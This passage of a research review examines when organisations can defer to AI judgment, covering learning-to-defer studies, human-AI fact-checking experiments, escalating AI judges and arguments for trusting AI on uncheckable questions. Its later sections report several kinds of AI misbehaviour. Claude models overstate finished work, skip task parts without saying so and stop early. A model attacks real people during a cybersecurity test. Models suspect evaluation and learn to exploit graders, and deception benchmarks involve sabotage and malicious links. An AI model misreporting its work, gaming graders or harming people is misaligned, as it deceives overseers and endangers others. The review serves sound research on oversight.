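Zhou and colleagues went further by withholding entire benchmarks, but the subjects still overlapped. When they withheld ChemLLMBench, which tests only chemistry, the predictor could still learn from 510 chemistry questions in two other benchmarks. They attribute part of the loss of accuracy on new benchmarks to demands that the training questions didn't cover, and they expect a broader set of questions to help. They didn't train a predictor on law alone and test it on chemistry. Such a predictor would have seen few questions that require advanced knowledge of natural science.

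Lin and colleagues tested conformal prediction across subjects, but they predicted sets of possible answers, not a model's accuracy.

A company with graded answers in several subjects can test this kind of estimate by hiding the answer key for one subject, estimating the accuracy there from the others, and then using the key to measure the actual accuracy. Repeating this for each subject would show how large the errors usually are. But if the subjects are all branches of law, an estimate for chemistry could be much further off than any of these trials suggests.

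## Experiments that divide judgments between AI and human raters

Once the company has found the domains where its model is weak, it can send questions in those domains to a person. This helps only if the person answers them better than the model does. A lawyer, for example, might do worse than the model on chemistry questions even if chemistry is one of the model's weak domains.

### When to pass a question to a person

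Chow's rule ignores who will answer the questions that the model declines. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel took this into account in 2018 with an approach called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule. Let a(x) be the chance that the model answers question x correctly and h(x) the chance that the expert does. The system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever

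$$h(x) \ge a(x)$$

If consulting the expert has a cost c, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, the left side becomes h(x) − c. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about a reaction and a chemist has a 90% chance. Deferring to the chemist is worthwhile if c is 0.1 but not if it is 0.3. Deferring to a lab assistant with a 60% chance isn't worthwhile even if c is 0.

The simplest way to apply the rule is to estimate the two chances separately and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag instead trained one network to do both jobs, with "defer" as an extra possible answer, so that training could focus on cases the expert gets wrong. They tested this on small photographs, using an expert simulated from real people's labels. The expert alone was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the method using separate estimates and 96.3% for the joint method.

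Deferring can also make a system less fair. In another experiment, a classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets as hateful or offensive more often if they were in African-American English. The difference in error rates was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.45 when the system compared confidence to decide which of the two should judge each tweet.

The rule for single questions also gives a condition for groups of questions. Let A be the AI's accuracy on all questions and s the share that people answer instead. If people have an accuracy of H_s on that share and the AI has A_s, the combined accuracy is

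$$A + s\,(H_s - A_s)$$

People who are less accurate than the AI overall can therefore still improve the result, as long as they are more accurate than it on the questions they receive.

### Fact-checking with a confidence threshold

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from replies that the Gemini chatbot gave to real users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. The answer key was the majority vote of three raters with special training in fact-checking.

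The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a rating. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They took the most common rating as its answer and the share of outputs with that rating as its confidence. The human raters were 475 people from the recruitment site Prolific, not selected for fact-checking skill. Each sentence got an average of 5.5 human ratings, and the researchers took the majority rating as the human answer.

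The researchers gave people the sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The first row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People answered 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%, so the combined accuracy was

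$$87.7 + 0.146 \times (71.3 - 60.5) = 89.3\%$$

That is about 30 more correct ratings than the AI gave alone. The method worked because the AI's accuracy fell by about 32 points from the high-confidence sentences to the low-confidence ones, while people's fell by only 11.

The gain might be smaller on new sentences, because Jain and colleagues used the same sentences to choose the 62% threshold and to measure the gain. Other thresholds below 74% also produced a gain, so it doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%. An appendix gives people's overall accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but this is still below the AI's.

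### What to show the raters

The AI rater also produced search results, quotations and reasoning that might help people with the difficult sentences. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a different group of about 72 people for each. The next table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

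| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and ratings | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The AI's reasoning and ratings helped people most when the AI was right, but made them much less accurate when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, meaning that people did worse with the AI's help than they would have without it. Also showing people the AI's confidence didn't prevent over-reliance, even though that confidence was fairly well calibrated. Ratings and confidence shown without reasoning caused it too. In a later test, a bonus for accuracy didn't remove it.

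Search results and quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues suggest that this evidence may be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Another group saw two outputs that argued for opposite ratings. This didn't cause over-reliance, but its accuracy was 64.9%, slightly lower than without help.

The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, so some of the improvement probably came from practice. The comparison between separate groups better measures what the evidence added. In that comparison, the evidence raised individual accuracy by 6 points on 14.6% of the sentences, or 0.9 points on the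 whole set.

A further round supports this interpretation. Individual raters without help were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing them search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. With majority votes, the combined accuracy of the AI and the raters was 90.3% without help, 90.5% with the evidence and 88.9% with the full output. Dividing the work was still more accurate than using the AI alone.

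A company would therefore have to repeat such tests as its staff gain experience. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that learns which expert should get a case and what information that expert should see.

### A test on nine kinds of questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a project that Jain also led, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the method on 1,886 questions from nine sources. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. The researchers also recruited 420 people through Prolific and used up to three human answers per question. They left out one source, on which the AI was 98% accurate, then used 40% of the remaining questions to set thresholds and the other 952 to test the method.

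In one of the two best versions, the system used the human answer only if people's confidence was above one threshold and the AI's was below another. The table shows this version's results.

| Source and task | Questions | People | AI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search: facts to look up | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY: long stories | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench: puzzles and reasoning | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
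| GPQA Diamond: graduate science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda: deception | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies: deception | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena: deception | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

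People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. A system that always picked the better answer would therefore have reached about 78% accuracy. But the overall accuracies imply that the AI was right and people wrong on about 28% of the questions, so a system that picked the human answer too often would have lost more right answers than it gained.

The questions the AI was least confident about were hard for it but just as hard for people, so its confidence didn't help predict which questions people would get right. The researchers took the lowest-confidence tenth of the questions from each source, or the lowest fifth for BIG-Bench. On the 122 of these in the test set, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people 35.2%.

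Even for a model with good discrimination, its chance of being right is not enough to decide when to defer to a person, because that decision also depends on whether the person would do better.

### Deception detection

In the three deception sources, people and the AI read transcripts and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In Hidden Agenda, for example, a tutor might try to make a student click a dangerous link. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent might carry out sabotage while doing office work. On these transcripts, every measure of the AI's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5.

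Xu and colleagues think this is a promising area for combining judgments because people and the AI made different mistakes. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation, such as an attempt to get a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats, such as suspicious links. The company could in principle assign cases by type of threat, but the researchers found this pattern by reading the results afterwards and haven't tested it on new transcripts.

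In SHADE-Arena, people and the AI disagreed on about 60% of the transcripts. Every answer was yes or no, so one of them was right each time. Always picking the right one would have raised accuracy from the AI's 58% to about 80%. That gain means people were right on roughly half of the AI's errors, which is what random guessing would achieve. The disagreements are therefore weak evidence that people had a skill the AI lacked.

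### Help on the hardest questions

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the low-confidence questions. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. It rose by 17 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5 points on questions it had got wrong, and that smaller rise could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

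Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it is milder than what Jain and colleagues found. When the AI was wrong, people were on average no less accurate with the suggestions than without them, though the suggestions did little to help them correct it.

In the other kind of help, the AI split each question into smaller ones, asked people to answer those it was less than 80% confident about, and then combined all the answers. On 20 questions from FACTS Search, this method was 55% accurate, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI. On the 17 deception transcripts, the method got every answer wrong. In one transcript, a tutor tried to make a user click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI split this case into ten questions about gardening and did not ask whether the tutor was suspicious.

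### Why the two studies differ

The task explains much of the difference. Jain and colleagues studied only fact-checking, where people could search the web. In Xu and colleagues' study, the most similar source was FACTS Search, where the gain was also 1.6 points but came from only three questions. On its low-confidence questions, people were right 45% of the time and the AI 30%, so the condition for a gain was met. But on the low-confidence questions about long stories, people were right 37.5% of the time and the AI 62.5%.

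The people in both studies were also not specialists, which matters a great deal for graduate chemistry, though perhaps little for a fact that anyone can look up. Across all questions, the AI led people by 19 points in the newer study and 7 in the older one. A larger lead probably leaves fewer groups of questions on which people do better.

The methods differed too. Xu and colleagues used a stricter test, measuring the gain on questions they hadn't used to set the thresholds. They calculated from the earlier results that detecting a gain like the one in fact-checking would take about 1,500 questions, and their test set had 952. The study therefore doesn't rule out a gain of about a point on such a mix of questions, but it gives no good evidence of one.

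### AI judges that pass cases to stronger models

If people can't do better than the AI, a stronger model might. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this with AI judges that choose the better of two answers or summaries. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a stronger model. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system leaves the case undecided.

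To measure a model's confidence, the researchers gave it five sets of examples of people's earlier choices, one set at a time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 on one benchmark, this cut the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10 and raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. They then set the thresholds using 500 human judgments and a binomial bound like the one in the five-step procedure for selective prediction.

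GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time on answers from Chatbot Arena. With a target of 85% agreement, the system decided 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, which satisfies the guarantee. GPT-4 made fewer than a fifth of these decisions, and two cheaper models made the rest.

The guarantee concerns agreement with people, not truth. If the people who supplied the judgments preferred a fluent wrong answer about a reaction, a judge that agreed with them would count as correct. Using human preference as the standard also changes the condition for deferring, because the majority of people is then right by definition and sending them an undecided case can't lower accuracy. A single person is less reliable, especially on the cases the system left undecided, where an average of 81.5% of people sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on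 the cases it decided.

Jung and colleagues also set the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The guarantee still held, but with the 85% target, the system decided only 55% of the cases. The experiment did not test a move to a new subject, such as chemistry.

Newer methods try to decide more cases. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, have the model judge each pair in both orders, because models often favor an answer for its position. If the two results conflict, the averaged confidence is low. They then accept the most cases they can while the accepted cases in the graded set satisfy

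$$\alpha \times \text{right} - (1-\alpha) \times \text{wrong} \ge 1$$

where α is the target error rate. With a target of 10%, 91 right judgments and 9 wrong ones just pass, since 9.1 − 8.1 = 1. The test used by Jung and colleagues would reject the same result, because the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The newer test is easier to pass because its guarantee holds only on average. In the experiments, the average error rate was 9.7 to 9.9%, so individual runs probably often exceeded 10%.

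The system in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, which lets it decide more cases within the same error limit. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a judge's confidence predicts its agreement with people less well when it must choose among 5 to 20 answers. Their system first makes a shortlist, then either picks from it or abstains.

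### When people are weaker than the AI even in its weak domains

If people do worse than the AI even on the questions where it is least confident, replacing its answers with theirs makes the results worse. On the 122 low-confidence questions in the study by Xu and colleagues, this replacement would have led to three fewer right answers.

The company could still refuse to act on such answers. The AI was wrong on 62% of those questions, so its low confidence was a useful warning even though nobody in the study could do better. The company would then decide based on the harm a wrong answer would do, as in Chow's rule, rather than on whether people are more accurate.

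A weaker rater's opinion can also help the company decide how far to trust an answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI has a 60% chance of being right, and a person whose errors are independent of the AI's has a 55% chance. If they agree, the chance that the AI is right rises to about 65%. If they disagree, it falls to about 55%. One such person shouldn't overrule the AI, but three who all disagree with it should, because together they are slightly stronger evidence than the AI's answer. In practice their errors are unlikely to be independent, since questions hard for one person are usually hard for others.

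The remaining option is to find more skilled raters or give raters an easier task. Neither experiment tested specialists, and a chemist might do much better than the people in these studies on the model's least confident chemistry answers. Someone who can't solve a chemistry problem might still be able to check whether a quotation supports a claim.

To test whether any of this works, the company needs people and the AI to answer the same questions, and an answer key more reliable than either to check both against. Jain and colleagues expect such keys to get harder to obtain as AI improves, and note that some subjects, such as moral reasoning, may already lack them.

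## The case for deferring to AI on questions nobody can check

Suppose the company's model has a good record on contract law, and the directors ask it whether to buy a small chemical manufacturer. Nobody will ever be able to check its answer, because the company will see the result of only one choice. Philosophy has similar questions, such as how much the interests of people who don't exist yet should count. In alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, experts disagree about whether methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones, and the answer might come too late to be useful.

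Lange (2025) asks when it is rational to defer to AI that is more accurate than human experts. On an uncheckable question nobody can measure accuracy directly, so the case for deferring has to start from questions that people can check. It needs three premises:

1. In domains that people can check, the model is accurate and its confidence is informative.
2. The uncheckable question draws on the same abilities.
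3. The model applies those abilities as fully, and reports its conclusions as candidly, when nobody can check the answer.

If all three hold, the model's judgment on the uncheckable question deserves about as much trust as its judgment on the others.

The alternative is usually to rely on people, whose answers to such questions nobody can check either. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* describes the view that if an AI system could handle moral uncertainty better than people can, refusing to defer to it would start to look like negligence. On this view the model doesn't have to be right every time, only more often than the people who would otherwise decide. Let h be those people's accuracy, q the chance that the premises about abilities and candor both hold, a the model's accuracy if they do, and b its lower accuracy if they don't. Deferring gives more right answers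 when

$$q\,a + (1-q)\,b > h, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{h-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose the directors would be right 65% of the time on yes-or-no questions like this one, and the model would be right 90% of the time if the premises hold. If the model would only be guessing when the premises fail, b is 50% and deferring is better once q exceeds 38%. If it would give persuasive wrong answers instead, and b is 30%, q has to exceed 58%. Nobody can measure these numbers for the purchase itself, so the directors have to judge the premises one at a time.

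### Where the track record comes from

The company can test the premise about accuracy and confidence with graded answers, one domain at a time. But the domains where AI does best are not a random sample. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, said that models are especially good at AI research and development. Developers work hard to make them good at it, and the results are fairly easy to verify, which lets a model improve through repeated attempts. If easy checking helps make a model accurate, a record from checkable domains probably overstates how well the model does elsewhere.

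In alignment research, a model can write the code for an experiment and confirm that it runs. But deciding whether the result applies to future models takes judgment, and a good record in programming is weak evidence that the model's judgment is good.

### Whether the question needs the same abilities

A contract law question usually comes with the contract and identifies the disputed clause, but the directors' question doesn't specify which facts matter. A good adviser might think to ask about polluted land, or about a chemist who would leave after the sale. Exams and benchmarks rarely test this ability, because the question writer has already selected the relevant facts. So the model could do very well in both law and accounting and still give poor advice on the purchase.

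Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Greenblatt, considers a much larger handover, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of making their successors safe and also make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt thinks these systems would have to match top human experts in several abilities that are hard to measure: doing conceptual research, anticipating safety problems, making good strategic decisions under uncertainty, and showing sound judgment where feedback is poor or absent. Developers have commercial reasons to improve some abilities, but Greenblatt worries that the hard-to-measure ones may lag behind and proposes working on them specifically. That work would be unnecessary if these abilities always improved along with accuracy in checkable domains.

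Greenblatt doesn't think the standard is impossibly high, despite the objection that alignment researchers disagree too deeply for anyone's judgment to be good enough. Greenblatt replies that poorer judgment, within the range of reasonable experts, would mostly slow the work down, perhaps by a factor of five, and that human researchers working without AI would have the same disagreements. The first systems also wouldn't have to be perfect, because they would help improve the judgment and alignment of later ones. But they would have to start out good enough to recognize an improvement, and Greenblatt says nobody really knows how good that is.

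A stricter view is that a track record counts only in the exact domain where it was earned. Its supporters point to superforecasters, who have excellent records on mostly geopolitical questions but who, they say, have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. Their forecasting skill evidently didn't carry over fully, even though both domains involve estimating probabilities.

Taken strictly, this view would rule out deferring to either AI or human experts on any uncheckable question, since no record can exist there. The directors would be left with their own judgment, which has no record either. Most people who favor the view therefore allow exceptions. They might defer to someone who keeps giving them arguments they can verify, or to someone who is both honest and much more intelligent than they are. The boundaries of a domain are also unclear. A forecast about AI regulation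 involves law, politics and technology, and hardly anyone has a record in all three.

### Effort and candor when nobody can check

A model may have the necessary ability and not use it. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes Greenblatt's experience using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce and extend a published experiment, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. If asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted it hadn't.

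The problem was worse on tasks that were harder to check. Greenblatt found that the models seemed to "barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks. Having another model review the work helped, but reviewers sometimes accepted misleading accounts of it, occasionally even when told to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Greenblatt suspects the main cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade, where work that only looks finished can earn the same reward as finished work.

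This is one person's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, on tasks chosen to be near the limit of their ability. Greenblatt also says it is often unclear whether a failure came from lack of effort or lack of ability. In the same essay, Greenblatt forecast a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like these, but thought it very likely that similar behavior would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.

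The question about future people is one such task. A model might answer it with a polished survey of familiar positions and leave out a difficulty that it could have found with more work. Readers wouldn't notice the omission unless they had found the difficulty themselves.

More recent evidence shows that a model may also fail to act on what it can correctly state. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people unconnected to it. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. Accurate answers to direct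 questions are therefore weak evidence that a model will use the same knowledge in the middle of a long task.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones can't train or select a model that can. Training normally works because someone can recognize a solution. If the graders can't, training rewards whatever convinces them, and the model learns to exploit their mistakes.

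Yudkowsky gives the example of a charitable foundation in 2020 that expects human-level AI around 2050 and wants to use a model to find out whether this belief is groundless. But whenever the foundation holds an essay contest on what it might be getting wrong, its judges give the prize to someone who says the risk from AI is even smaller than the foundation thinks. A model trained on those judges' approval would learn to give reassuring answers too. Yudkowsky adds that his own institute would face the same problem.

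Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, calls this concern "garbage-in, garbage-out" and proposes that people grade how a model does research instead of what it concludes. Graders would check whether the model updates sensibly on new evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrollment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal.

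The developer would train several models in slightly different ways to form what Clymer calls a parliament of advisers. If the developer asked them whether to release a new model, for example, the advisers would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, then give a combined answer. Clymer thinks the developer should defer to their advice if it is better than the conclusions people would otherwise reach, even though he doesn't expect it to be perfect.

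The disagreement is mainly about whether people can recognize good research when they can't judge its conclusions. People judged models' explanations poorly in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, which gives some reason for doubt. But they saw one explanation at a time, whereas Clymer's graders could watch how a model's views change over a whole project.

Critics of the proposal replied that the real danger is subtly flawed work that is hard to tell apart from good work. Clymer answered that models trained to look for subtle flaws would find them, to the extent that people can identify such flaws in training. This answer doesn't cover the flaws that no grader notices, which are the subject of Yudkowsky's objection. Clymer also concedes that a model trained this way might learn only to make its reasoning appear reasonable, and that the proposal fails if the model is secretly pursuing other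 goals.

### Deferring to an expert who doubts their own judgment

Suppose the model tells the directors that the purchase has a 70% chance of paying off, but adds that another adviser may well have better judgment. Philosophers have studied whether it makes sense to defer to an expert who says this. The traditional principle, called Reflection, is to adopt the expert's probability as your own:

$$P(A \mid \text{the expert's probability for } A \text{ is } x) = x$$

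Reflection, the rule that you adopt the expert's probability, works well for a weather forecast. If the forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, so do you. But suppose Bob, who may be the best available expert, thinks there is only an 80% chance that he is. If you suppose that Bob is the expert, Reflection requires you to give that claim a probability of 80%, as he does. The laws of probability require 100%, because you have just supposed that the claim is true. So nobody can follow Reflection on every question when the expert is unsure of being the expert.

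Kevin Dorst, Ben Levinstein, Bernhard Salow and other philosophers avoid the contradiction by thinking of deference as a choice about decisions. You defer to an expert if you would rather act on the expert's probabilities, combined with your own preferences, than on your own probabilities. Preferring this for every possible decision turns out to be equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as you on any reasonable measure, such as the Brier score. Their principle, Total Trust, is weaker than Reflection. For any quantity X and threshold t, it requires

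$$E[\,X \mid \text{the expert's estimate of } X \ge t\,] \ge t$$

Suppose you think the purchase is equally likely to succeed or fail. You also know that the adviser will give success a 90% chance if the purchase is going to succeed and a 20% chance if it isn't. When you hear 90%, you can be certain of success, so the 90% that Reflection requires is too low. Total Trust is satisfied, because 100% is at least 90%. Acting on the adviser's numbers is better than acting on your own, since their average Brier score is 0.025 and yours is 0.25.

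Applied to a large set of answers, Total Trust requires that answers given with at least 90% confidence are right at least 90% of the time, and that those given with at most 20% confidence are right at most 20% of the time. It allows confidence that is too moderate, like the adviser's, but not too extreme. Model Y from the first section, which had 90% average confidence and 50% accuracy in its weak domain, would fail. A model's uncertainty about its own reliability is therefore no obstacle to deference if its stated probabilities already account for it.

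The principle can also apply to only some questions, so the directors could defer to the model on legal risks but not on strategy. However, the principle assumes that the expert reports its probabilities honestly. It also gives the directors no evidence that the model is more accurate than they are, so they still need the three premises to show that.

### Models that suspect a test

Most evidence for the premises comes from tests, and a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. If it tries harder on questions that look like an exam, its measured accuracy gap may not match the gap in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Those tests examined conduct, so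 the model might be less suspicious of an ordinary chemistry question.

Suspicion alone doesn't show that behavior changes. Anthropic's audit linked internal signs of suspicion to a specific choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gave little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

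METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in Anthropic's Risk Report that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review relied entirely on Anthropic's report. If limited capabilities are the main reason to think the risk is low, that reason will weaken as models become capable enough for people to want to defer to them.

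### Partial substitutes for an answer key

A strategic memo that nobody can evaluate today may be much easier to judge in six months, when some of its predictions have come true or failed. But whether a line of alignment research is sound may stay disputed for years. Greenblatt and Clymer suggest several tests based on answers that exist, or will exist, somewhere else.

| Substitute | Premise it mainly tests | Main weakness |
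|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that resolve later | Accuracy and informative confidence | Nobody sees the result of the option not chosen |
| Discoveries made after the training data ends | Same abilities | Later knowledge may leak into the data |
| Unpublished research | Same abilities | Agreement with researchers doesn't prove that they are right |
| A similar subject that experts can judge | Same abilities | The similarity is itself a matter of judgment |
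| Training with weak graders, then testing with strong ones | Effort and candor | Even strong graders miss some errors |

Before asking about the purchase, the company could have the model predict events in the chemical industry over the next few months, such as price changes and plant closures. If about 80% of the predictions come true, the company would need roughly 96 of them to measure the model's accuracy to within 8 percentage points. The results would be a much better guide to whether to trust the model on the purchase than a record in contract law, though they still wouldn't test whether the model can identify the right questions to ask.

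Forecasting can also test whether a model uses its full abilities. Greenblatt imagines taking a model that has never trained on forecasting, giving it a huge amount of resources, and asking it to predict as well as it can. If it used its abilities fully, it might train a copy of itself to forecast, correct for differences between the copy's data and its own, and combine several methods. If it did much less, that would show that it doesn't always use the abilities it has.

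Clymer suggests testing whether a model can make discoveries by leaving everything after 2020 out of its training data and seeing whether it finds the key results of the following years, possibly including alignment research from 2020 to 2025. Filtering the data this thoroughly is difficult, so Greenblatt suggests that developers may have to train a new model from scratch on older text. Testing on unpublished work avoids most of this trouble. Greenblatt mentions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk both have unpublished conceptual research that a model could try to reproduce or improve on.

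A developer can test a model's candor by deliberately using weaker graders. It might train the model on legal answers graded by law students, then have both the students and experienced lawyers grade a new set. If the students rate the new answers much higher than the lawyers do, the model may have learned to impress its graders instead of getting the law right. Repeating the test with better graders and longer tasks would show whether the problem shrinks, and the developer could extrapolate to tasks that nobody can grade, though Greenblatt expects the extrapolation to be rough.

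None of these tests settles a purely philosophical question. Greenblatt notes that in philosophy, extra effort often can't produce a highly accurate answer to compare with, so a model trained or selected on human judgments may imitate them, including their mistakes. Greenblatt also expects behavioral tests to help developers improve their models but not to give much assurance, and assumes developers will have ruled out deliberate deception by other means.

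Greenblatt considers deferring task by task, because the evidence will be better for some tasks than for others. People could rely on AI for work where it has passed suitable tests and do the rest themselves, including strategy if necessary. The company might let its model settle routine legal questions while the directors decide on the purchase. Greenblatt expects partial deference to become important well before full deference, but thinks people may eventually be too slow to do their share.
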